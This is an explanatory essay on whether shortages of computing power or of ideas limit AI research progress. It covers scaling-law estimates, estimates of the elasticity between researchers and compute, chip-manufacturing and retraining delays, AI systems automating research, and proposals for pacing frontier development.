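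Later researchers traced the mistake to the small size of Kaplan's models and to details that matter less in large ones. For example, Kaplan had left out the parameters that represent individual words, which make up a large share of a small model. The error was hard to notice because it made little difference at small scales. According to a formula from Gundlach and colleagues, a developer who follows the old rule at 10^20 FLOP needs only 1.2 times as much computation as one who follows the new rule. The ratio rises to 3.4 at 10^22 and about 18 at 10^24.

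Individual improvements can mislead researchers in the same way. Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5, has said that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Patel and Han may have found an example among their recipes. The recipe for GPT-NeoX, an open model, beat GPT-2's at every budget from 10^17 to about 3 × 10^18 FLOP, then fell behind at 10^19. The reversal may have been noise, since GPT-NeoX still predicted unseen text better.

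Rejecting an idea that would have worked on a larger model is harder to detect than accepting one that fails there, because nobody runs the larger test. Testing an idea at several sizes helps researchers avoid both mistakes, since it shows whether the idea's advantage grows or shrinks with size. The largest runs take most of the computation. If each model takes ten times as much as the one before, the last accounts for about 90 percent of the total. Karpathy did a short version of this when he checked on a larger model what his agent had discovered in five-minute training runs.

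### What past discoveries cost

Important ideas may not need much computation to discover, even if they show their value only in large runs. Barnett listed 36 pretraining innovations that developers used in Llama 3 or DeepSeek-V3 and estimated the computation behind the experiments in each original paper. The experiments for the Transformer took about 4 × 10^19 FLOP on eight chips. A single H100 running at 40 percent of its peak speed could do that in little more than a day.

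Nine of the innovations needed almost no computation, because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematics and researchers didn't have to train whole models to check them. Some of these still needed a lot of hardware. For example, researchers tested one method of spreading training across many chips on the equivalent of almost 500 H100s.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a legal cap on computation. About half would have needed no more than was used to train GPT-2, roughly 2 × 10^21 FLOP. A cap on hardware equal to eight H100s would also have allowed about half. Barnett concludes that caps alone are unlikely to slow the search for better methods dramatically, and that US controls on chip exports are unlikely to slow it much in rival countries.

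The estimates may be too low because they count only the experiments in the published paper, leaving out failed ideas, early trials and most later tests on larger models. They may also be too high, since researchers with less computing power would presumably have used it more carefully, and some could have made the same discoveries with less computation. Among innovations that needed a significant amount of computation, the amount grew about 2.5-fold per year. If that continues, the median will be about 10^24 FLOP in 2028, so a cap that once allowed half of the innovations would block far more of them.

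Barnett's results are more consistent with scale-dependent progress than they first appear. The Transformer took little computation to discover because its advantage was already large in 2017, about 77-fold by Gundlach and colleagues' estimate. Capping experiments at GPT-2's level of computation would have allowed the discovery, but if the cap had also applied to training, developers could not have built the large models in which the advantage keeps growing. The same cap would have ruled out the experiments behind the Chinchilla rule, which used about 10^23 FLOP. But the rule only about halves the computation needed for a run the size of GPT-2's, so developers under the cap would have lost little by not knowing it.

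Barnett's count also gives every innovation equal weight, but Gundlach and colleagues estimate that a single change accounts for 72 percent of the progress, counted in doublings. The number of innovations a cap allows is therefore a poor guide to how much progress it allows.

Forethought similarly concludes that if the largest gains need large runs, a cap on the size of training runs would also slow efficiency gains, leaving less need to restrict research itself. Using an earlier, higher version of Gundlach and colleagues' figures, Forethought calculates that efficiency doubled about every 7 months as training runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if they had stayed at 10^18 FLOP. Most of that slower progress also came from the switch to Transformers, so it would have been slower still without a change that large.

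### Scarce ideas or scarce tests

The speedup researchers would get from twice the computing power depends on whether they are short of chips or ideas. Suppose a laboratory has twenty promising ideas a month and enough chips to test ten. If its researchers can't tell which ideas are good, doubling the chips should double their discoveries. If they already test the best ideas first, the other ten tests will add less. After that, the laboratory has no more ideas to test, so doubling the chips again would help only if researchers used them for larger or more reliable tests.

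People who think ideas are scarce therefore expect a doubling of computing power to help mainly by making the next model larger. The history of the Transformer supports this view, since its experiments were cheap by the standards of large companies in 2017 and a lack of chips probably didn't delay it. A few changes account for most of Gundlach and colleagues' total, which also suggests that very valuable ideas are rare.

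Some people think the number of ideas researchers can test limits their progress. In their view, plausible ideas are common, but most fail, and researchers can't tell which will work without trying them. They therefore expect doubling computing power to bring more discoveries, though at most twice as many. Paino's remark and the large share of computing budgets that laboratories spend on experiments both fit this view. Barnett's low figures are weak evidence against it because they leave out failed attempts.

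Some improvements grow with scale, which gives researchers another reason to want more chips, even if they have few ideas. On the fitted curves, doubling the computation for each test increases the Transformer's advantage over the LSTM by about 30 percent. A larger advantage is easier to distinguish from chance and from the effects of poor tuning. Forethought argues that if nobody had invented the Transformer by 2026, even a badly built one would now beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it.

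The historical record can't show how much each shortage matters, because the number of researchers and the supply of chips grew together. Their importance probably also depends on the kind of improvement. A new design like the Transformer needs an unusual idea, and many small tests of existing designs may never produce one. Better data depends more on trial and error. Patel and Han report AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that many past improvements in training text look like ones automated researchers could find just by training models on different versions and comparing the results. If so, extra computing power should speed up work on data more than the search for new designs, at least while tests on small models still predict which text helps large ones.

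## Can more researchers make up for a shortage of experiments?

A laboratory that cannot get more chips can add human or AI researchers and hope that better thinking will make up for the missing experiments. Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one input can replace another. It matters for AI because companies may soon be able to multiply their research labour much faster than they can build data centres.

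### A formula for research effort

Suppose research has two inputs, experimental compute (K) and labour (L), which together produce an amount of research effort (F). Economists often combine such inputs by raising each to a power, taking a weighted average and then reversing the power:

F = [a·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − a)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)).

Here a is the weight on compute and σ is the elasticity of substitution. The formula is called a constant elasticity of substitution production function because σ stays the same whatever the mix of inputs. Compute and labour are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if it is below 1, in which case more of one is of limited use without more of the other.

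For example, give the two inputs equal weights and count today's amount of each as 1. If σ is 0.5, the formula becomes

F = 1/(0.5/K + 0.5/L).

With the same compute, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort to 1.33 times its original level, and a tenfold increase raises it to 1.82 times. As the number of researchers grows without limit, the term 0.5/L approaches zero and F approaches 2, so adding researchers can at most double research effort. This is Amdahl's law again, applied to a cycle that spends half its time on computation.

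At an elasticity of exactly 1, the formula becomes K^a·L^(1−a), and the ceiling disappears. With equal weights, a hundred times as many researchers produce ten times the effort. At an elasticity of 2, they produce about thirty times the effort, and even a laboratory with no chips could make some progress.

| Researchers, with compute fixed | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.83 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
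| 2 times as many | 1.33 | 1.40 | 1.41 | 1.46 |
| 10 times as many | 1.8 | 2.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
| 100 times as many | 2.0 | 6.0 | 10 | 30 |
| 1,000 times as many | 2.0 | 10 | 32 | 266 |
| Unlimited | 2 | 32 | No limit | No limit |

The result also depends on the weights given to researchers and compute. Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimate that compute makes up about two-thirds of a leading laboratory's research spending, and they use that share as its weight. At an elasticity of 1, a thousand times as many researchers would then produce only ten times the research effort, instead of the 32 times produced with equal weights.

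More effort also doesn't reduce calendar time proportionally. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, and discoveries may get harder as the easy ones run out. The formula leaves out steps that must be done in sequence, so it can't show how long a result will take.

### Evidence from four companies

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first estimate of this elasticity for AI research. They wanted to know whether a shortage of chips would prevent a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster without new hardware. If the elasticity is below 1, a fixed supply of chips caps total research effort, no matter how many AI researchers there are.

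Their method relies on prices. When compute becomes cheaper relative to wages, a company that wants to keep its costs down will use more compute per employee. The easier it is to replace people with compute, the larger the shift. If w is the average wage and r the price of compute, the formula implies that

ln(K/L) = constant + σ·ln(w/r).

For instance, if wages rise by 1 percent relative to the price of compute and companies respond by using 2.6 percent more compute per employee, the elasticity is 2.6.

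Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations from 2014 to 2024, each covering one company in one year. Eleven are for DeepMind, and the rest are for OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek. They took staff numbers from a business database, training computation from Epoch AI, and chip prices from rental rates. Wage data came from financial statements and other sources, such as job advertisements.

They then estimated the elasticity in two ways. Using the raw amount of experimental compute, they got 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes. For the second estimate, they assumed that useful experiments have to grow with the largest models, so they measured compute by how many experiments of that size it could run. This gave an elasticity of −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that extra researchers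 are useless without extra experiments.

An invented example shows how the same purchases can lead to both answers. Suppose compute becomes ten times cheaper relative to wages, and a company responds by using thirty times as much per employee. Its spending on compute per employee triples. Because a lower price led to higher spending, compute and labour look like substitutes, with an elasticity of about 1.5.

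Now suppose that the largest training runs grew a hundredfold over the same period, and that each useful experiment grew in proportion. An experiment then costs ten times as much as before, even though compute is cheaper, and the company can run only 30% as many per employee. The company tripled its spending on experiments even as they became more expensive, which suggests that it had no good replacement for them, and the elasticity is now about 0.5.

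### How far to trust the estimates

No company had published how much experimental compute it used each year, so Whitfill and Wu assumed it was always a third of training compute. They took the ratio from a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. If the true ratio were higher by the same factor for every company and year, their estimates wouldn't change, because the error would only affect the constant. The figure cited by Cunningham and colleagues, that about 90 percent of OpenAI's R&D computing in 2024 went to work other than final runs, is therefore not a problem in itself. But if the ratio changed over the years, both of Whitfill and Wu's estimates could be wrong.

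The assumption most weakens the estimate based on frontier-sized experiments. If experimental compute is always a third of training compute, every company can run the same number of these experiments each year, and the number per employee varies only with the number of employees. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that this estimate "could be badly wrong" for that reason.

Taking account of the size of training runs completely changes the raw-compute estimate, which shouldn't happen if raw compute is the right measure. Whitfill and Wu's own checks also show that this estimate varies more than the other one when the data or method changes.

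| Analysis | Elasticity with raw compute | Elasticity with frontier-sized experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main result | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 | −0.13 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| Compute prices calculated differently | 0.89 | −0.13 |

Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, but the main estimate is above 1 and 0.89 is below it. The figure for 2020 onwards is so uncertain that it could easily be below 1 too.

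They list other weaknesses. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, the formula treats all workers as equally able, and many of the wages are guesses. Much else was also changing when the companies chose their staff and chips, so prices may not explain those choices. They tried to correct for this using local wage levels and got similar results. The study covers only four companies, so it is more useful for identifying the main disagreement (whether experiments must grow with the largest models) than for settling it.

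### Thinking in place of testing

Before this study, Epoch AI used an estimate of 0.7 from research on US factories. With equal weights, that estimate would limit research effort to between five and six times today's level. Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, argues in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (2025) that labour can replace compute more easily in AI research than in a factory.

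One of his objections is that most factory studies measure what happens soon after a change, before companies have had time to reorganise. Over longer periods, the elasticity seems to be closer to 1. The ratio of labour to equipment also varies by only about a factor of two in these studies, while automated research could raise it a thousandfold or more. Sceptics reply that bottlenecks are common elsewhere in the economy, so it would be surprising if AI research had none. The lack of evidence about very large changes also weakens both sides' arguments, since it gives no reason to expect easy substitution either.

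Davidson also expects abundant labour to produce better ideas and better-designed experiments. *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that thinking can replace an experiment. The researchers trained models that differed by a code change, which took effect only after the first fifth of training. Given a description of the change and the results up to that point, two language models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, correctly predicted which run would end up better in all 36 pairs. Picking the run that was ahead at that point was right 46 percent of the time.

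These were changes to a single set of runs, and predicting the effect of a completely new idea may be much harder. Sceptics accept that better planning would help at first, but argue that once researchers have planned their experiments as well as they can, more thinking adds nothing, and each new discovery will take more tests than the last.

Stopping bad runs early would also free some chips. Zhao and colleagues collected 682 training runs and asked language models to predict the rest of each one from its first fifth. When they used the forecasts to choose which pretraining run to continue in each group, they came very close to the best result with 34 to 43 percent less computation than a method that kept the runs that were ahead at the time. A laboratory that saved as much on all its work could run 1.5 to 1.7 times as many experiments.

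Using forecasts to stop runs early would be valuable, but it is a one-time gain and far too small to keep up with a thousandfold increase in labour. Even if a laboratory stopped every run after a fifth of its planned length, it could only run five times as many. No forecasting method could reliably identify runs that were going to fail, which would have been especially useful.

### Whether small experiments are enough

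Smaller tests could save far more computation. In *Small-Scale Experiments*, Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) found that models with as few as 4 million parameters can be used to predict how larger ones will behave. Such a model trains in less than an hour on one chip. Earlier researchers had often found models this small unreliable. Lourie and colleagues blame poor choices of settings such as the learning rate, to which small models are very sensitive. At 4 million parameters, only 8 percent of randomly chosen settings came close to the best result, compared with 28 percent at 134 million.

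Researchers fitted curves to results from models with 4 to 34 million parameters and tested the predictions on models with up to 268 million. When they tried 4 or 16 combinations of settings at each size, they found no clear pattern. With 64 they could see one, and with 256 they could accurately predict the larger models' results.

Trying 256 combinations still takes little computation at the smallest size. If the amount of text grows in proportion to the model, training one 268-million-parameter model takes about 4,500 times as much computation as training one with 4 million, so all 256 small runs together use about 6 percent as much as the single large one. This supports Davidson's view that careful work can replace a good deal of computation, and AI agents could do much of the tuning.

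Josephson (2025) gives the sceptics' reply in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, arguing that the algorithmic improvements that help large models most also take the most compute to find and confirm. The Transformer's growing advantage at larger sizes partly supports this, although its original experiments used little compute. Lourie and colleagues' largest model was also tiny by the standards of leading companies, and they warn that small errors build up when researchers extend a curve. They expect research on training data to need different methods, which is a serious limitation if better data accounts for much of recent progress.

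Davidson gives another reason to think that experiments needn't become a bottleneck. When algorithms become twice as efficient, a laboratory can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability on the same chips. An AI workforce that improved algorithms would therefore increase the supply of experiments as well as labour.

Sceptics reply that the important experiments are the ones close in size to the largest training runs, for example those that use 1 percent as much computation. Better algorithms don't let a company run more of these experiments if it uses the same improvements to train a more capable model with all its chips. Davidson answers that the number of such experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade, because the largest runs have grown faster than the total supply of AI computing power. If these experiments were essential, progress should have slowed.

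A commenter on Davidson's post pointed out that a single company may not have to run fewer experiments of a given relative size as its models grow. If it raises its spending on each model from $1 million to $100 million and its research budget by the same factor, it can run as many as before. Davidson thinks that laboratories have increased their largest runs faster than their total computing power, but he isn't confident of this. Published figures on experimental compute over time would settle the question.

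### Better researchers and the limit on speed

Besides adding more workers, AI could increase research labour by being more able than people and thinking faster. The factory studies don't measure these effects. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers estimated how much faster AI would progress if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one instead of its median one. The median answer was six times.

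Eight guesses are weak evidence. Another commenter questioned whether ability can grow without experiments. Researchers learn which ideas are promising from the results of earlier experiments, and that judgment goes out of date as the field advances. Davidson replied that AI systems could share what they learn. If a step forward takes a thousand experiments, one person might see the results of ten, while every copy of an AI researcher could learn from all of them.

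Davidson also considers the low ceilings implausible in themselves. An elasticity of 0.5 implies that trillions of superhuman researchers could only double the pace of progress with today's chips, and he finds any limit below ten times today's pace hard to believe. But sceptics can accept a low limit, and the interviews with AI researchers don't rule it out. Forethought summarised them as suggesting that progress might be 2 to 20 times faster with abundant AI labour.

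The field's history provides a better argument against a low elasticity, at least for raw compute. According to one commenter, the compute available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude since 2012, while the number of people working at the frontier has grown by only three or four. If the two were strong complements, there should by now be too few researchers for more chips to help much, and companies should have shifted spending from chips to people. Instead, they have kept buying huge numbers of chips.

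Davidson accepted this as an argument against a low elasticity for raw compute. He thought it was much weaker against the view that progress depends on experiments close to the size of the largest runs, because the number of such experiments has changed far less. The disagreement therefore depends on the same assumption that separates Whitfill and Wu's two estimates.

Davidson's best guess is an elasticity between 0.83 and 1. He writes that the exact value in this range makes little difference until labour has grown about a hundred thousandfold. With equal weights, however, a thousand times as much labour produces ten times the effort at 0.83 and 32 times at 1, which is a large difference for anyone predicting dates. He put the chance of a software intelligence explosion at 10 to 40 percent, defining it as effective training compute growing at least a hundred thousandfold within a year without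 more hardware. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were additional chips.

### Proposed experiments

More recent assessments have not resolved the question. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the 2025 results inconclusive. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, describe the evidence on compute as "mixed". They think the limited data suggest that an intelligence explosion can't happen through software alone if experiments need to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but they say it is unclear whether experiments need to grow that way.

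Without a reliable estimate of how well extra researchers can make up for a shortage of experiments, forecasters have to make an assumption. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) treats experimental compute as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the model simple, so extra researchers make no difference in its model. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves shortages of experimental compute to future research. A forecast based on either model can't show whether more researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

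Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies measure the effect directly by giving research teams random amounts of labour and experimental compute. Random assignment would ensure that differences in results didn't come from better teams getting more chips. Whitfill and Wu also plan randomised trials. The experiment would be expensive with human researchers, so Cunningham and colleagues propose AI labour as a cheaper substitute. Companies could spend even less by asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

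Small changes in the number of researchers would reveal little about the elasticity of substitution between researchers and compute. With equal weights and fixed compute, doubling the researchers raises effort by 33 percent at an elasticity of 0.5 and by 46 percent at 2. Few experiments on research progress could reliably detect that difference, and managers' guesses would certainly be too imprecise. With ten times as many researchers, the increases are 82 percent and 333 percent, which are much easier to tell apart. A company could test a tenfold increase by running more AI agents, though it couldn't easily add that many people to a team.

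*RSIGym* (2026) describes a test environment that could support part of such an experiment. An AI agent receives a fixed research budget and decides how much to spend on generating data, training models and evaluating them. When the money runs out, the environment stops any training run still in progress. Researchers can change the budget while keeping everything else the same. To measure how well AI labour substitutes for experiments, they would also have to vary the amount of labour separately from the experiment budget.

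Ho and Whitfill propose giving researchers randomly assigned compute budgets and measuring how many improvements they find. They also want to test how well improvements found in small runs carry over to large ones, which would address the main disagreement more directly. But testing at the scale of the largest models requires enough computing power for a frontier training run, so only a few companies could do it. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments consider requiring AI companies to report how they divide research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research.

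## If AI systems do the research, what still takes time?

A company with thousands of AI researchers, each thinking many times faster than a person, could plan experiments and write code in a fraction of the time it takes today. It would still have to wait for factories, training runs and, at least for a while, human decisions. Some of these waits would delay all the other work, but others would matter much less than their length suggests.

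### Fast thinkers and slow factories

Eliezer Yudkowsky (1996), later a prominent writer on the dangers of AI, made an early case for a sudden acceleration in a few lines of a message to an internet mailing list. Computing power doubles every two years. Once the researchers are themselves programs, it doubles every two *subjective* years, meaning two years of thinking as the researchers experience it. The first doubling takes two calendar years and makes the researchers twice as fast. The second therefore takes one year, the third six months, and so on:

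2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + ... = 4.

On this argument, computing power becomes infinite four years after programs match human researchers.

Robin Hanson (1996) replied that computing power is not the same as intelligence, and asked why each doubling should take the same amount of subjective time. If every doubling needs twice as much thinking as the one before, the extra speed only cancels the extra difficulty, and each generation of computers still takes two years. If the difficulty grows faster, generations get longer.

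For chips, the difficulty seems to have grown more slowly. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated in 2020 that keeping up Moore's law took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Over about twenty doublings, that means each doubling took roughly 15 percent more research than the last. If thinking twice as fast is worth as much as twice the researchers, Yudkowsky's four years become about 4.7.

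A bigger problem for the argument is that making a chip takes more than thought. In *Thinkism* (2008), Kevin Kelly gave that name to the belief that enough intelligence can solve any problem without experiments. He wrote that thinking about every fission experiment ever done would not produce a working fusion reactor in a day, and that physicists a thousand times smarter would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. Many experiments on living things take months or years because cells grow and age at their own pace. People can simulate a cell faster than it lives, but they still have to check the simulation against real cells, which takes calendar time.

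Kelly accepted that a superhuman AI would speed up science, perhaps a great deal. He argued against a scenario in which the AI solves protein folding within hours and receives custom-made proteins by courier two days later. AI has since become very good at predicting protein shapes, and can do it in minutes. But the program that made the breakthrough in 2020 learned from well over 100,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over about fifty years.

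Chip manufacturing fits Kelly's description fairly well. A new high-end processor typically takes two to three years to design. The design then goes to a factory, where each silicon wafer spends about three months passing through more than a thousand steps. Packaging and testing add several weeks. Designers often find mistakes in the first chips and have to send a corrected design through the factory.

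Suppose a generation of hardware takes 24 months to develop, including six months for two passes through the factory. Faster researchers shorten only the other 18 months.

| Doubling of computing power | All work speeds up | Six months stay fixed |
|---|---|---|
| First | 24 months | 24 months |
| Second | 12 months | 15 months |
| Third | 6 months | 10.5 months |
| Fourth | 3 months | 8.3 months |
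| Fifth | 1.5 months | 7.1 months |
| Total for any number of doublings | Never more than 48 months | No limit |

Kelly's objection rules out the singularity, because with the fixed six months computing power never becomes infinite. Its growth still accelerates greatly, from 1.4-fold per year at the start to fourfold per year eventually. Chipmakers could shorten the factory time somewhat, since wafers spend much of it queuing for machines. But a new manufacturing technology usually needs new equipment and often a new factory, which takes years to build.

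Yudkowsky later doubted that the pace of chip design follows the speed of the designers' computers so closely. In his essay *Sustained Strong Recursion*, he asks what would happen if Intel's engineers had to work on computers from 1998. He thought it would be badly wrong to expect them to add only as many transistors per year as engineers did in 1998. However, those engineers are people, so a faster computer improves their tools but not their thinking speed, whereas the engineers in the 1996 argument run on the chips themselves.

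Kelly's objection is weakest for AI software. An experiment on a language model is a computation, so better chips or better code can shorten it. A few tests still depend on events outside the computer, such as a study of how people use a model over several weeks. But most of the experiments in earlier sections had no such limit, and AI systems doing research could make programs more efficient and then run more copies of themselves on the chips they already had, without waiting for new ones to be made.

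### Choosing directions and checking results

In June 2026, Anthropic described how much of its research and engineering its Claude models were doing. One of its tests is a small version of the research cycle. Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to speed it up as much as it can without introducing errors. It rewrites the code, runs it, times it and tries again. In May 2025, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster on average. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster.

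Anthropic warns that the 52-fold result is not a real-world training speedup, because it depends on how much the starting code can be improved. Companies have presumably removed most of the obvious waste from the code for their largest runs. The comparison with people is more informative. In less than a year, Claude went from doing slightly worse than a person working for half a day or a day to doing far better, on a task where someone else had set the goal and the measure of success.

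A second project gave Claude more freedom. The question was whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Anthropic scored each method by how much it closed the gap between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. Two human researchers closed about 23 percent of the gap in about a week. A group of Claude agents, which proposed their own hypotheses and shared findings, closed 97 percent in 800 hours of combined work, using about $18,000 of computing.

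That is $22.50 per agent-hour, much less than an AI researcher costs. The agents also worked about ten times as many hours as two people do in a week, so they were not necessarily better per hour. They worked in parallel, so the 800 hours took far less time than the 33 days a single agent would have needed.

The agents' result did not carry over cleanly to the large models in Anthropic's products. As with drug screening and small training runs, a method that does well in a quick, small-scale test may fail in the setting it is intended for. If someone has to repeat each promising result on a large model, those runs still take time, however quickly the agents produce candidates.

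People had also chosen the problem and written the scoring rules. To test whether Claude could help choose a research direction, Anthropic looked at 129 moments in real research sessions when a researcher had taken a detour. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. Another Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's step 51 percent of the time in November 2025, and Mythos Preview's 64 percent of the time in April 2026.

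The researcher was known to have chosen badly in these cases. In 127 other cases, where the researcher's choice was already strong, the models' suggestions won only about 20 percent of the time. Models are getting better at avoiding mistakes that people make, but the test gives little reason to think they could choose directions as well as a good researcher on a good day.

Anthropic argues that AI could speed up progress a lot even without good judgment of this kind, because most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. That probably describes most of the work, and it fits the evidence that trial and error matters a lot for training data. It fits the history of model design less well, because Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the efficiency gains to one change, the switch to the Transformer.

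Checking has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, where people could not review code as fast as Claude produced it. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, and by May Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the code. Suppose a change once took eight days to write and one to review. If writing now takes one day, the change is finished in two days instead of nine, and review takes half of the total time instead of a ninth. If the team also makes eight times as many changes, reviewers have eight times as much to read, and changes start to queue for review.

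Anthropic now has Claude review every change as well. The company estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website, so people would still have had to catch most of them. Employees also have to choose among many more project ideas than they can pursue. AI may take over more of the reviewing and choosing, as it took over the coding, but if people stop checking the work, the company has to trust AI systems without reading what they produce.

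### Training each new generation

Even if AI systems did all the research and development, a company would have to train each new model before it could use most of its discoveries. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough research note by Tom Davidson for Forethought, estimates how much this would slow AI progress.

He first ignores training time and considers a world where AI does all AI research. Better software makes the AI researchers more productive, but further improvements get harder to find. His best guess is that software has to double in efficiency about five times before the pace of progress doubles, though the number could be as low as two or above ten.

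Once the training run is included, each cycle has two steps, improving the software and training a new model with it. The pace of the whole cycle doubles only if both steps take half as long. Five doublings of software efficiency halve the first step, and a sixth can halve the second. The company would normally use that sixth doubling to train a better model with the same computation, but it could instead train an equally good model with half the computation, which takes half the time on the same chips. Doubling the pace therefore takes six doublings, five to make the models more capable and one to shorten training.

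A simple sum gives an idea of what the extra doubling costs in calendar time. If the first doubling of software takes D months, and the pace doubles after every N doublings, each doubling takes 2^(−1/N) times as long as the one before. All the doublings together take

D/(1 − 2^(−1/N))

months. Yudkowsky's argument is the case where N is 1 and D is two years, which gives four years. The table uses a first doubling of one month.

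| Doublings to double the pace, without retraining | Total time without retraining | Total time with one more doubling | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 months | 3.4 months | 71% |
| 2 | 3.4 months | 4.8 months | 42% |
| 5 | 7.7 months | 9.2 months | 19% |
| 10 | 14.9 months | 16.4 months | 10% |

Software can't become infinitely efficient, so the totals are useful for comparing speeds but aren't predictions. Retraining adds about a fifth to the time in the middle case and matters most in the extreme scenarios, where progress would otherwise speed up almost immediately.

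Davidson then built two spreadsheet models, one with retraining and one without. Both begin on the day a company finishes training an AI that can do all AI research. In the version with retraining, the company uses half of the chips that trained the AI to search for better algorithms, and the other half to keep training the AI with the algorithms found so far. In the version without retraining, it uses all the chips for research, and every discovery takes effect immediately.

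| Doublings to double the pace | No retraining | First run took 100 days | First run took 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 27 months | 16 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 16 months | 10 months |
| 2 | 3 months | 10 months | Not calculated |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 4.6 months | 3.2 months |

Retraining now makes the acceleration take about three times as long if the first training run took 100 days, and about twice as long if it took 30 days. Under the first argument, retraining seemed to make it take only a fifth longer.

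The difference comes mostly from what happens before the spreadsheets start. In the first argument, companies gradually shorten their training runs as research speeds up, so the runs are already short when AI takes over completely. The spreadsheets start with software progress about ten times faster than in 2025, but with a training run still as long as in 2025. New algorithms then arrive much faster than the company can put them into a model. After 60 more days of training, the model has had only 1.6 times as much effective training as at the start, because the 100 days of earlier training still make up most of the total. The 30-day version starts with less earlier training, so it speeds up sooner.

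The more realistic result depends on how suddenly AI takes over research. A company that expects this has a reason to shorten its training runs in advance, and the largest runs could probably be much shorter. A company taken by surprise would be stuck for a while with a model that took months to train, like GPT-4.5.

Both calculations are rough. For day 200, the table in Davidson's note gives about 13 times as much effective training as at the start, while his text gives 100 times. The first argument also assumes that research stops while a model trains, which overstates how much retraining slows progress. Some improvements, such as better tools for the model or code that runs it more cheaply, need no retraining. Davidson thinks these could allow a very fast acceleration even if training stayed slow.

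### When six weeks cost three days

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its security and alignment. He called this "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

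The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind AI 2027, modelled the effect on the whole field and estimated a median delay to dangerous capabilities of two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Both descriptions can be right, because six weeks is a long time to fall behind a rival that keeps training but barely changes the date when somebody reaches a given capability.

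Even inside one company, research continues when a new model is late. Suppose the new model would make researchers 10 percent faster than the one they have now. If it arrives 42 days late, they spend those days doing work that would have taken about 38 days with the new model, so they lose just under four days. Anthropic also continues its smaller experiments during the delay, and it can use most of what it learns from them in the training run when it starts.

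The loss would be greater if each new model were much better at research than the last, because the old one would then be a poor substitute, or if the delay recurred with every model. Amodei separately proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days after training a new frontier model before using it for their own AI research, and Anthropic has committed to 14 days. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (ASI is artificial superintelligence), Gould and Bostock (2026) tested such a wait in the AI Futures Project's model. They also found that research continues with the previous model, which is only slightly behind.

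*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), a proposal from the AI Futures Project, suggests moving chips from capabilities research to other uses, such as serving customers and safety research.

| Change | Estimated delay |
|---|---|
| One company starts one pretraining run six weeks late | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait before research use of each new model | 37 days |
| 60-day wait before research use of each new model | 126 days |
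| Reallocation of chips from January 2027, with a 15 percent cap | About a year |

The estimates have slightly different endpoints, and all come from one group or its model, so errors in that model could affect every row. The ranking is still plausible, because postponing one training run lets nearly all research continue, while removing chips slows every experiment that needs them.

### How strong the feedback is now

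If AI speeds up research only a little, the gains soon run out. In September 2026, Cunningham and colleagues estimated how much AI would have to help with research for AI progress to keep speeding up even if the number of people and chips stayed the same.

They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Opus 4.7. The feedback loop has three links:

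- More research effort leads to more efficient algorithms. Both have roughly tripled every year, so Cunningham and colleagues assume that 1 percent more effort eventually gives 1 percent more efficiency.
- More efficient algorithms lead to more capable models. Judging by the effect of extra training computation, 1 percent more efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index.
- More capable models increase research effort, by an unknown percentage per point.

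The loop sustains itself if 0.065 points are enough to produce another 1 percent of research effort. One point then has to produce at least 1/0.065, or about 15 percent, more research effort.

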